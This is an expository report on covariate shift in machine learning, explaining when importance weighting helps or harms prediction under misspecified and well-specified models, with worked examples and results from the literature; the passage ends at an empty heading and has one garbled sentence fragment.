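# Covariate shift: when correcting for it helps a learner and when ignoring it works better

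## What covariate shift is and how reweighting corrects for it

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a statistical model receives in use follow a different distribution from the inputs it was trained on, while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.) It occurs in spam filtering, robot control, brain-computer interfaces and, very often, medicine. The standard remedy is to weight the training examples unequally, so that together they resemble the inputs the model will receive. The mathematics behind this remedy is short and correct, but training without weights often gives predictions that are just as good or better.

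Suppose a hospital trains a model to estimate patients' risk of heart disease from age, blood pressure and a few blood tests. Most of its patients are under 65. A second hospital, in a town with many retirees, then adopts the model. A 75-year-old with given readings has the same risk in either town, but such patients are rare in the first hospital's records and common at the second hospital. Mismatches like this are common because older people are often less likely to take part in clinical studies. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out that collecting more data from the same place does not correct them.

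We write X for the inputs (age and readings), Y for the output (whether disease follows) and f for the model. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y), often the squared difference, measures how far a prediction is from the truth. The expected loss, or risk, is the average of ℓ over a whole distribution of patients. The training data come from the source distribution, here the first hospital's patients. The target distribution describes the patients the model is used on, here the second hospital's. The second hospital needs the expected loss under the target to be low, but ordinary training minimises the average loss over the labelled source examples, which estimates the expected loss under the source.

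Any joint distribution of inputs and outputs splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). P(X) describes how often each kind of patient walks in, and P(Y|X) gives the chance of each outcome for a patient of that kind. Covariate shift means that P(X) differs between source and target and P(Y|X) does not. With pₛ for source densities and pₜ for target densities:

> source: pₛ(x, y) = pₛ(x) · p(y|x)
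>
> target: pₜ(x, y) = pₜ(x) · p(y|x)

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, credit this definition to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). A model predicts lung cancer five years ahead from a person's recent smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban is introduced. The ban changes the mix of smoking habits in the population but not the risk that goes with any particular habit, setting aside passive smoking and similar complications.

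### Other shifts that look similar

Label shift reverses the roles of inputs and outcomes, so P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August.

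Label shift violates the covariate shift assumption that P(Y|X) stays fixed. Suppose cough is the only input, and that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. By Bayes' rule, a coughing patient has pneumonia with a probability of about 0.8% when the disease affects 0.1% of patients, and about 30% when it affects 5%. If the disease becomes this much more common, a method that holds P(Y|X) fixed will badly underestimate the risk. Anyone who knows the new P(Y) can correct for label shift by using Bayes' rule to adjust the old model's probabilities.

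The direction of cause is a rough guide to which assumption fits. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the output, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift is the natural one when the output causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. But if the inputs fully determine the output, both assumptions can hold at once. In that case, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) often favours methods for label shift, because labels are usually much simpler than inputs.

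Many authors use the term concept shift for a change in the input-output relation, P(Y|X), between source and target. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm from Epic Systems because of spurious alerts. According to Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the COVID-19 pandemic had altered the relation between fevers and bacterial sepsis, so the same reading no longer carried the same risk. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* treats a shift only as a possible explanation for the extra alerts, and notes that even accurate alerts disrupt a hospital short of resources.

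Small details of how the data were collected can determine which kind of shift a user faces. Dockès and colleagues simulate a model that estimates the volume of a tumour from a CT scan, where the image depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent. Discarding noisy images produces covariate shift, because it selects on X alone and so changes the mix of images but not P(Y|X). If patients with a low dose of contrast agent tend to drop out instead, more of the brightness in the remaining images comes from the agent. A given brightness then corresponds to a smaller tumour on average, so P(Y|X) is different in the training data.

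Whether a shift is a covariate shift also depends on the choice of inputs. The shift in the heart-disease example is one only because age is among the inputs. If the model left out age, a given blood pressure would go with a higher average risk in the retirement town than in the first hospital, so P(Y|X) would change.

### The importance-weighting identity

The second hospital wants the expected loss under the target but has labels only from the source. The bridge between them is the importance weight, or density ratio, of an input:

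> w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

Inputs that are common in the target and rare in the source get large weights. Multiplying each loss by its weight turns a source average into a target average:

> Eₛ[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)] = ∫∫ [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y) · pₛ(x) · p(y|x) dx dy
>
> = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) · pₜ(x) · p(y|x) dx dy = Eₜ[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The source density cancels, which completes the proof. The proof relies on the covariate shift assumption that p(y|x) is the same in the source and target distributions, which is why it has no subscript. If it differed, the correct weight would be the ratio of the joint densities, pₜ(x, y) / pₛ(x, y), which cannot generally be determined from unlabeled target inputs. Statisticians had used the same method, called importance sampling, for half a century before Shimodaira to compute averages over distributions they could not easily sample from.

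A small example illustrates the identity. Suppose 80% of the first hospital's patients are under 65 and 20% are older, while the second hospital's split is 40% and 60%. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a younger patient and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for an older one. If the model's average loss is 0.1 on younger patients and 0.3 on older ones, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14 at the first hospital and 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22 at the second. The weighted source loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.22, which equals the expected loss at the second hospital, and calculating it requires no labels from there.

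Importance weighting as a training method follows directly. Instead of the plain average loss, the learner minimises

> (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

over the n source examples. Support vector machines, decision trees, random forests and neural networks all accept weights on their training examples, so the learning algorithm itself needs no redesign.

The identity requires only that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source, so pₛ(x) > 0 wherever pₜ(x) > 0. This is usually called the support condition. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. If women were merely rare in the data, larger weights could restore the balance, but reweighting cannot add women to a dataset that has none. The source data then put no limit on the loss for the missing group. Inputs that occur in the source but never in the target don't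 affect the identity, because they get weight zero.

### Where the weights come from

In practice, the analyst doesn't know pₛ or pₜ. But the second hospital usually has its own patients' records, without outcomes, and these are enough to estimate w(x) because it depends only on inputs. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues therefore describe importance weighting as two separate steps, estimating the weights and then training with them.

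Estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other tends to work poorly, because density estimation is hard when the inputs have many dimensions, as Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) explain in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. The separate estimates are also unnecessary, since only the ratio matters.

A classifier can supply the ratio directly. Pool the source inputs and the target inputs, discard the outcomes, and mark each record with the hospital it came from. Then train a probabilistic classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict that mark from x. With nₛ source records and nₜ target records in the pool, the odds that a record with inputs x came from the target are

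> P(target|x) / P(source|x) = [nₜ · pₜ(x)] / [nₛ · pₛ(x)]

and therefore

> w(x) = (nₛ / nₜ) · P(target|x) / P(source|x)

The factor nₛ / nₜ corrects for having more records from one hospital than from the other. With 1,000 patients from the first hospital and 500 from the second, in the proportions given above, the pool holds 200 older patients from the source and 300 from the target. The odds that an older patient came from the target are therefore 1.5, and multiplying by 1,000/500 gives a weight of 3. For younger patients the counts are 800 and 200, so the odds are 0.25 and the weight is 0.5. The classifier must produce accurate probabilities, not just correct guesses about the hospital, because the weights are calculated from those probabilities. In *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer also use a discriminative approach that models neither input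 distribution, but they learn the weights and the final predictor in a single optimisation problem.

Two other methods are standard. Kernel mean matching maps the inputs into a very high-dimensional feature space and chooses one weight per source example so that the weighted average of the source inputs in that space is as close as possible to the average of the target inputs. KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure of Sugiyama and colleagues, models the weight function as a sum of bell-shaped functions with non-negative coefficients. It chooses the coefficients that bring ŵ(x) · pₛ(x) as close as possible to pₜ(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

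None of these estimators uses Y. This is convenient, but the weights therefore reflect any difference between the two sets of inputs, including differences unrelated to heart disease.

### The puzzle

A shift-unaware method trains on source data as if the target had the same distribution. The main example is ordinary unweighted loss minimisation. A shift-aware method also uses the target inputs, in this report mostly through importance weighting and its variants. Shift-aware methods would seem to have a clear advantage, because under covariate shift the weighted loss, with correct weights, is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on the target, while the unweighted loss generally is not.

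The results are much more mixed. Dockès and colleagues predicted whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked. They trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000 whose ages could follow a different distribution. Reweighting for age helped a linear model but harmed gradient boosting, a flexible method that adds up many small decision trees. Gradient boosting predicted better than the linear model with or without the shift. This is only one task and one kind of shift, but with 90,000 people in the training set, it is hard to blame the harm from weighting on too little data.

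In their work on kernel mean matching, in the volume that Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited, Arthur Gretton and colleagues found large gains from reweighting when the learner's model was simpler than the true relation. When they tuned the model's complexity to the data, reweighting sometimes helped, but in most cases it made no difference or did slight harm. This second finding carries some weight because they are proponents of the method.

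Part of the explanation is that the identity holds for one fixed f, while training compares many candidates and keeps the one with the lowest score. Noisy scores, even if they are right on average, can lead to a worse choice than slightly biased scores that vary less. Unequal weights add noise. In the example above, 1,000 weighted records give roughly the precision of 500 equally weighted ones, so their effective sample size is about 500.

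Whether reweighting helps depends on the model class, which is the set of relations that f can take, such as all straight lines. The class is well-specified if it contains the true relation between inputs and outputs, and misspecified otherwise. For example, if risk curves upward with age, no straight line fits it at every age. The best line for patients in their forties is a poor one for patients in their eighties, so the weights improve the fit for the target hospital by giving more influence to the kinds of patients who are more common there. If the class contains the true curve, that curve is the best answer in both hospitals, and the weights only add noise. Shimodaira proved that, in large samples, the density ratio is the best weighting for a misspecified model and equal weights are best for a correct one.

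Storkey concludes that covariate shift needs no correction in principle, because a true model of P(Y|X) gives the same prediction for a patient whatever the other patients look like. In his view, weighting mainly saves computation by letting a model that is too simple overall fit well in the region that matters. Sugiyama and colleagues accept that a rich enough model makes weights unnecessary in the limit, but object that such a model has a huge variance with finite data. An analyst must therefore choose a model of intermediate complexity, and the usual tool for choosing it, cross-validation on held-out source data, is biased under covariate shift unless it uses the weights. The disagreement is about practical models and samples of ordinary size, where both the model class and the weights are only approximately right.

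## When the model cannot represent the true relation

The case for importance weighting is clearest when the model is misspecified, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Shimodaira proposed it for this situation in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

### Shimodaira's argument

The argument concerns parametric models, which have a fixed number of coefficients, together called θ. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the observed outputs most probable, which means minimising the average of −log p(y|x, θ). With normally distributed noise of constant variance, this is ordinary least squares.

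1. At a single input x, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the true distribution of outputs. Any other θ adds a penalty D(x, θ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true p(y|x) and the model's version of it. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation showing that this penalty is never negative.
2. Over a whole population, the extra loss is the average penalty, ∫ D(x, θ) · p(x) dx. Under covariate shift D is the same function in the source and the target, so only p(x) differs.
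3. If some θ brings the penalty to zero at every input, that θ is best for every p(x), which is why a well-specified model needs no weights in large samples. If no θ does, a lower penalty at some inputs generally means a higher one at others, and the best compromise depends on how common each input is. The source has one best fit, θₛ, and the target has another, θₜ.
4. As the sample grows, the unweighted average loss approaches the expected loss under the source, so unweighted training converges to θₛ. The weighted average approaches the expected loss under the target, by the importance-weighting identity, so weighted training converges to θₜ.

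More data therefore doesn't correct the unweighted fit, but only concentrates the estimate more tightly around θₛ. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a lower bound for unweighted loss minimisation that supports a similar conclusion.

Step 3 includes the word "generally" because the two best fits of a misspecified model can be the same. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, say only that they may differ. Suppose that risk curves upward with age, that women's risk is lower than men's by the same amount at every age, and that the model is linear in age and sex. If the two hospitals differ only in their proportion of women, and men and women have the same age distribution in both, the best linear fit is the same in both, because the model's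 error depends only on age. We 

ights matter in the limit only if the shift changes how common the inputs are where the model errs.

### A three-point example

Suppose the input takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, the true relation is y = x², and the model is a straight line. The source probabilities of the three inputs are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the target probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. In the source, x averages 0.8, y averages 1.2 and xy averages 2.0, so the covariance is 2.0 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.04. The variance is 0.56 and the slope is 1.857. In the target the covariance is 3.6 − 1.2 × 2.0 = 1.2, the variance is again 0.56 and the slope is 2.143. Each line must also pass through the average point of its own population, which gives

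> source's best line: −0.286 + 1.857x
>
> target's best line: −0.571 + 2.143x

| Input | True output | Source's line | Squared error | Target's line | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.286 | 0.082 | −0.571 | 0.327 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.571 | 0.327 | 1.571 | 0.327 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.429 | 0.327 | 3.714 | 0.082 |

The two lines agree at x = 1. Each line is more accurate at the input that is common in its own data, which is x = 0 for the source and x = 2 for the target. Averaged over the target probabilities, the squared approximation error is 0.278 for the source's line and 0.229 for the target's.

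The importance weights here are 0.5, 1 and 2. Multiplying them by the source probabilities gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so with unlimited source data, weighted training recovers the target's line exactly. But this removes only 0.049 of the 0.278, or about 18%. The remaining 0.229 comes from using a line, and no weighting can reduce it. The weighted line is also worse for the source population, with an error of 0.278 there, compared with 0.229 for the unweighted line. Someone who needs one model for both hospitals would have to decide which hospital's patients count for more.

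### Partial weights

Steps 3 and 4 describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. For moderate samples, Shimodaira found that the best weights lie between equal weights and the full density ratio. He chose the weights using an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss.

One way to set up the options in between is to raise each weight to a power a between 0 and 1. Equal weights correspond to a = 0 and full importance weights to a = 1. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, study this family for linear models. Write m(x) for the true average output at x. With power a, the estimate converges to

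> θ(a) = the θ that minimises Eₛ[w(X)ᵃ · (m(X) − f(X; θ))²]

so the power moves the limit from the source's best fit to the target's. In the three-point example, a = ½ gives weights of about 0.71, 1 and 1.41. The limiting line is −0.414 + 2x, and its error on the target is 0.240. The square roots of the weights thus do about three quarters of the work of the full weights.

The estimate still varies around θ(a) from sample to sample. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for known weights, this variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Its size depends on the noise and the model's approximation errors, both multiplied by w(x)²ᵃ. This is the square of the weight w(x)ᵃ, so large weights have a disproportionate effect. A higher power reduces the bias and usually raises the variance.

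In their simulations, the model was linear, but the true relation had six inputs, with cubic terms in two of them and one interaction. The source samples ranged from 50 to 200 examples. Unweighted least squares did particularly well when the sample was small and the outputs were noisy. As the noise fell, stronger weighting did comparatively better because bias became the larger part of the error.

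Zhang and colleagues also predicted the weights of babies born in the United States in 2024 from models trained on births in 2016. For each draw, they measured how much each method's mean squared error exceeded that of the best method. With 50 training births, the excess was 0.0112 kg² for unweighted least squares and 0.0142 kg² for full importance weighting. With 200, it was 0.00088 kg² and 0.00099 kg². A linear model of birth weight is surely misspecified, yet full weighting had a larger error than unweighted least squares at every sample size they tried. A data-driven average over eleven powers of the weights had the smallest error throughout. The relation between the mothers' characteristics and birth weight may also have changed between 2016 and 2024, so the test does not cleanly isolate the effect of covariate shift.

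### Kernel ridge regression and projections

Shimodaira's result covers models with a fixed number of coefficients. Many later theorists studied nonparametric models, which become more flexible as data accumulate, and often concluded that these models do not need weights. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, pointed out that most of this work assumes the model class contains the true relation. Under that assumption, parametric models don't need weights in large samples either. They therefore analysed flexible but misspecified models.

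They chose kernel ridge regression because one formula covers many model classes. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction at x is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs. The method minimises

> (1/n) · Σ v(xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ · ‖f‖²

over the class H of functions that the kernel can generate. Here v is any weight function, ‖f‖ measures how complicated f is, and λ sets the price of complexity. A linear kernel gives linear models. Gaussian kernels give smooth nonparametric curves, and neural tangent kernels give models that behave like wide neural networks.

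The central idea is the projection of the truth onto H. This is the function in H that lies closest to the true relation, where "close" means a small average squared difference over some distribution of inputs. For an input density q,

> f_q = the f in H that minimises ∫ (f(x) − m(x))² · q(x) dx

In the three-point example, the best lines for the source and the target are two projections of the same parabola. Any weight function v, scaled to average 1 over the source, defines a density q(x) = v(x) · pₛ(x). Equal weights give q = pₛ, and importance weights give q = pₜ.

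Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate converges to f_q, for whichever q the weights imply. With distances measured as root mean squared differences over the target, their bound has the form

> distance from estimate to target projection ≤ (a term that vanishes as n grows) + (distance from f_q to target projection)

The second term doesn't depend on n. It is zero for importance weights, and √0.049, or about 0.22, for an unweighted line in the three-point example. If H contains the true relation, the term is zero for any choice of weights because all the projections are the same, so the analyst can choose the weights that give the least variance.

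This extends Shimodaira's result considerably, but not to every nonparametric model. The proof requires the projection to exist in H. Gaussian kernels are universal, meaning that functions in H can approximate any target function with a finite mean square arbitrarily closely. If the true function lies outside such an H, no function in H is closest to it, because another is always closer. The projection can therefore exist and differ from the true function only when the kernel is not universal, as with linear and polynomial kernels, approximations with a fixed number of random features, neural tangent kernels of finite width, and additive kernels.

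A model with an additive kernel fits a separate curve of any shape to each input and adds the curves up, so it is nonparametric but cannot represent an interaction. Suppose two drugs are harmless alone but together raise a patient's risk by 20 percentage points, and that patients take them independently. In the best additive model, drug A adds 20 points times the share of patients who take drug B, which is 2 points in a hospital where 10% take B and 10 points in one where half do. More data from the first hospital will not move the estimate from 2 to 10, but importance weights that match its patients to the second hospital's will.

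### The simulations

Gogolashvili and colleagues tested the theory on a one-dimensional problem and supplied the true weights. The source inputs were normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5, and the target inputs were normal with mean 1.5 and variance 0.3. The true relation was m(x) = exp(−1/x²ᵏ), with a little noise. For k = 1, this is a smooth valley around zero. For k = 25, it is almost a step function, close to 0 between −1 and 1 and close to 1 outside. About 84% of source inputs fall between −1 and 1, while about 82% of target inputs are above 1.

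With a Gaussian kernel and k = 1, the unweighted method had a slightly lower error than the weighted one when each used its best λ. With k = 25, the weighted method did better. The paper attributes the difference to greater misspecification. Strictly, neither true curve belongs to the Gaussian kernel's function class, because every derivative of both is zero at x = 0, and the only function in the class with that property is zero everywhere. Since the kernel is also universal, the theorem about differing projections doesn't apply to either run. The experiment instead shows that weights can help a flexible model at a finite sample size when the true function is hard for it to approximate, which is perhaps a more useful finding.

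A second experiment, with k = 1 and polynomial kernels of degree 1 to 7, is closer to the theorem. At degree 1 the model is linear regression, and weighting clearly helped, since the unweighted line fitted the source data and predicted the target badly. Each run was repeated 100 times, but λ was fixed at 1, so we can't tell from this comparison how the two methods would perform when well tuned.

### Clipped weights

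A common remedy for very large weights is to cap them, replacing w(x) with min{w(x), c}. By the argument above, a fixed cap below the largest weight generally makes the estimate converge to the wrong projection. In the three-point example, a cap of 1 changes the weights from 0.5, 1 and 2 to 0.5, 1 and 1. As the amount of data grows, the fitted line then converges to −0.5 + 2x, which has an error of 0.250 on the target.

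Gogolashvili and colleagues show that raising the cap with the sample size avoids this. If c grows as a suitable power of n, the estimate still converges to the target projection, and its guaranteed convergence rate comes arbitrarily close to the best rate possible without any shift. The gain is largest when the weights are unbounded. For a finite-dimensional class, such as polynomials of fixed degree, and the heaviest-tailed weights their theory allows, the error bound falls as n^(−1/3) without a cap and almost as n^(−1/2) with one. Halving the bound therefore takes eight times the data without a cap and little more than four times with one. These are upper bounds, so the uncapped method may do better. The right growth rate for c also depends on how heavy the tail of the weights is, which an analyst would seldom know.

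### Would a bigger model do?

If the error comes from a model that is too simple, the obvious remedy is a richer model. In the three-point example, adding an x² term lets the model match the truth at all three inputs, which removes the whole error of 0.278, while weights remove 0.049. The UK Biobank results of Dockès and colleagues fit this pattern.

The drawback of the curve is its higher variance. Noise with variance σ² adds roughly 2.3σ²/n to the unweighted line's expected squared error on the target, and 3.5σ²/n to the curve's. With a noise standard deviation of 5, the curve becomes the better choice at about 110 examples. That is a small sample, but this problem has only one input. Zhang and colleagues used 20 characteristics to predict birth weight, and a model with all their squares and pairwise products would have more than 200 coefficients, too many for plain least squares on their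 largest sample of 200 births.

A penalty like the λ above makes such models usable by discouraging the most complicated fits. But a penalized model again has to compromise, so at a given sample size it can behave much like a misspecified one. This is probably what happened with the Gaussian kernel and the near-step function. It also supports the reply by Sugiyama and colleagues that analysts end up with models of intermediate size, for which the weights still matter.

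An additive model cannot closely approximate an interaction, but a smooth kernel can approximate a function with a jump as closely as one likes, though slowly. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, study this second kind of misspecification for a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression. They prove that the weighted estimate converges to the true function, not just to a projection of it, at a rate that depends on how far outside the class that function lies. If the class consists of functions on an interval with a square-integrable first derivative, and the weights are bounded, their bounds give an error that falls as n^(−1/3) for a true function inside the class and roughly as n^(−1/4) for one with a jump. At these rates, halving the error takes 8 times the data in the first case and about 16 times in the second.

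In this second situation weights are not needed to reach the right limit, provided they are bounded. If no weight exceeds B, the expected squared error on the target is at most B times that on the source:

> Eₜ[(f(X) − m(X))²] = Eₛ[w(X) · (f(X) − m(X))²] ≤ B · Eₛ[(f(X) − m(X))²]

An unweighted method that converges to the truth on the source therefore also converges to it on the target. But if B is 100, the source error may have to become very small before the bound is useful, and until then weights can still improve the predictions.

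## When the model can represent the true relation

A well-specified model has the same best fit in both hospitals, so targeting the right function does not require weights. In a finite sample, weights affect only how much the estimates vary around that function.

The weights that best reduce this scatter don't depend on where the model will be used. If the noise has the same variance at every input, least squares is most precise with equal weights. If some patients' outcomes are noisier than others', it is most precise when each patient's weight is inversely proportional to their noise variance.

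### How well any method can do

Shimodaira compared weighted likelihood methods only with each other and only in large samples. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) asked whether any method could beat unweighted maximum likelihood with a finite sample.

Their answer uses the Fisher information, which measures how much an example reveals about the coefficients θ. If a small change in a coefficient makes the observed outputs much less probable, the data pin that coefficient down. If the outputs stay about as probable, the data hardly constrain it. The Fisher information is the average curvature of the loss at the true coefficients θ*:

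> I = E[∇²(−log p(Y|X, θ*))]

Here ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives, with one row and one column per coefficient. The curvature usually depends on x, so the source and the target have different information matrices, Iₛ and Iₜ. Two approximations connect them to the error on the target:

1. With n source examples, the maximum likelihood estimate scatters around θ* with covariance Iₛ⁻¹/n.
2. An error e in the coefficients raises the expected loss on the target by ½ · eᵀ Iₜ e.

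Averaging the second over the scatter in the first gives

> expected excess loss on the target ≈ tr(Iₜ Iₛ⁻¹) / (2n)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Ge and colleagues prove that unweighted maximum likelihood achieves an error of this order, up to a logarithmic factor, once n passes a certain threshold. They also prove that every other method has an expected excess loss of at least tr(Iₜ Iₛ⁻¹)/(50n) for some true coefficients in any small region. This covers methods that know both input distributions exactly. Unlabelled target inputs show where the predictions will matter, but they contain no information about θ.

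Because of the factor of 50, another method could still be better by a constant factor, which would matter to an analyst. In large samples, classical Cramér–Rao theory rules out most such gains.

### The formula for linear regression

With noise variance σ², the loss in linear regression is (y − xᵀθ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its second derivative is x xᵀ/σ². So Iₛ = Sₛ/σ² and Iₜ = Sₜ/σ², where Sₛ = Eₛ[X Xᵀ] and Sₜ = Eₜ[X Xᵀ] are the second-moment matrices of the inputs. The noise variance cancels in the trace, but it returns when we convert the loss to squared error, which multiplies it by 2σ²:

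> expected squared error on the target, beyond the noise ≈ σ² · tr(Sₜ Sₛ⁻¹) / n

Without a shift, the trace is the number of coefficients. If the inputs have mean zero and are uncorrelated in both populations, the trace is the sum of the inputs' ratios of target variance to source variance. An input that varies little in the source and a lot in the target therefore increases the amount of data needed. If one of 20 inputs has 25 times as much variance in the target as in the source, and the others have the same variance in both, the trace rises from 20 to 44, and the same accuracy takes 2.2 times as much data.

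The weighted estimate has a different constant:

> weighted: σ² · tr(G Sₜ⁻¹) / n, with G = Eₛ[w(X)² · X Xᵀ]

Ge and colleagues show that when the model is well-specified, the weighted constant is never smaller than the unweighted one. The table gives both constants for two examples. The first is the three-point example, with the true relation changed to one the model can represent. The second has 20 independent, normally distributed inputs and no intercept. The entries are large-sample values, in multiples of σ²/n.

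| Model and shift | No shift | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, three-point example | 2 | 2.29 | 2.50 |
| Curve with an x² term, three-point example | 3 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 20 inputs, one mean moved by 1 standard deviation | 20 | 21 | 58 |
| 20 inputs, one mean moved by 2 standard deviations | 20 | 24 | 1,223 |

The weights make no difference in the second row because the curve passes through the average output at each of the three inputs. In the last row, a shift in a single input makes the weighted fit about 50 times less efficient than the unweighted one.

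A shift can reduce precision even if it doesn't affect the outcome. In a logistic regression example, Ge and colleagues move the target inputs by a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the outcome. The error still grows in proportion to d + r², where d is the number of inputs, because the estimated coefficient for that direction is not exactly zero. For the weighted fit, the effects of such shifts multiply. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses a model in which each irrelevant input that shifts by τ multiplies the leading term of the weighted error by 1 + τ²/3, so ten such inputs with τ = ½ more than double it.

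Ge and colleagues' bound for weighted likelihood requires a bounded density ratio. Their result for the unweighted fit doesn't, but it does require a smooth loss with a single minimum, invertible information matrices, and a large sample. With 20 inputs and a shift of two standard deviations, the sample size threshold is about 530 examples for linear regression and about 10 million for logistic regression, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They concede that the logistic threshold may be far from tight.

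### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the majority label among the k training inputs closest to the new one. It relies only on the risk changing gradually with the inputs, so it can represent almost any relation. Importance weights would change its predictions little, because neighbours that lie close together usually have similar density ratios, which nearly cancel in the vote. The prediction depends much more on whether any training inputs are nearby.

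Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this with a transfer exponent γ. It is the smallest number for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

> Pₛ(ball of radius r around x) ≥ C · r^γ · Pₜ(ball of radius r around x)

at essentially every target input x and every radius r, on a scale where the whole input space has diameter 1. If the density ratio is bounded, γ is 0. If the target is uniform on [−1, 1] and the source density falls to zero at the origin like |x|, the density ratio is unbounded but γ is only 1. If the target inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface inside a three-dimensional source, no density ratio exists, and γ is again 1. In the opposite direction, from the surface to the full space, γ is infinite.

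With a single input, a risk curve of bounded slope and a target spread evenly over the input's range, the classifier's excess error rate falls as n^(−1/(3+γ)) without further assumptions. Halving it takes 8 times as much data when γ = 0, 16 times when γ = 1 and 64 times when γ = 3. Ignoring constants, 10,000 source labels reduce the error about as much as 1,000 target labels when γ = 1 and 100 when γ = 3.

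A plain nearest-neighbour classifier achieves this rate. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no classifier can improve on it in the worst case, even one that knows both input distributions. Knowing the exact importance weights can therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

### Kernel ridge regression

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study the kernel method of the previous section on the assumption that the true function f* belongs to the class. If no density ratio exceeds B, the unweighted fit has a squared error on the target of at most about

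> λB · ‖f*‖² + σ²B · (log n / n) · Σ μⱼ / (μⱼ + λB)

The first term is the bias from the penalty λ, and the second comes from the noise. The μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the kernel, which fall faster for smoother function classes. For functions with a square-integrable first derivative, they fall as 1/j², and with the best λ the bound is of order (σ²B log n / n)^(2/3). Ma and colleagues prove that no method can do better than (σ²B / n)^(2/3) for every pair of distributions with this B. In the worst case, a shift therefore raises the error as much as dividing the sample size by B would, and weighting can reduce that error by at most a logarithmic factor.

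The unweighted fit works when the density ratio is bounded by B because every pattern of inputs that matters in the target also appears in the source, at least 1/B times as strongly. Without a bound, the unweighted fit can fail. The ratio can be unbounded even for similar distributions. If the source is normal with variance 0.9 and the target is normal with variance 1, it grows without limit in the tails. For such cases, Ma and colleagues assume only that Eₛ[w(X)²] is at most V². They weight the source examples so that, on average, the sample has the target's second moments, and they truncate the weights at √(nV²) to limit the variance. With 10,000 examples and V² = 4, the cap is 200. The weighted fit then reaches nearly the same rate as the unweighted fit does under a bounded ratio, with V² in place of B.

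This shows that truncated weights work but leaves open whether the unweighted fit fails. In *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift*, Fan, Guo and Shi (2025) say only that the unweighted fit may be suboptimal when the ratios are unbounded. They remove a restrictive condition on the kernel from the earlier proof and extend the analysis to related methods such as gradient descent. In the first-derivative example, if all moments of the weights are finite, their bound on root mean squared error falls as n^(−1/4) with untruncated weights and at a rate arbitrarily close to n^(−1/3) with truncated ones. Liu and Guo find that for kernels with especially favourable properties, weighting attains near-optimal rates without truncation, however severe the shift.

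So weights may still be useful in a well-specified model if it is nonparametric and the density ratio is unbounded. In the parametric setting of Ge and colleagues, weights are not useful, whether or not the density ratio is bounded.

### Tuning depends on the shift

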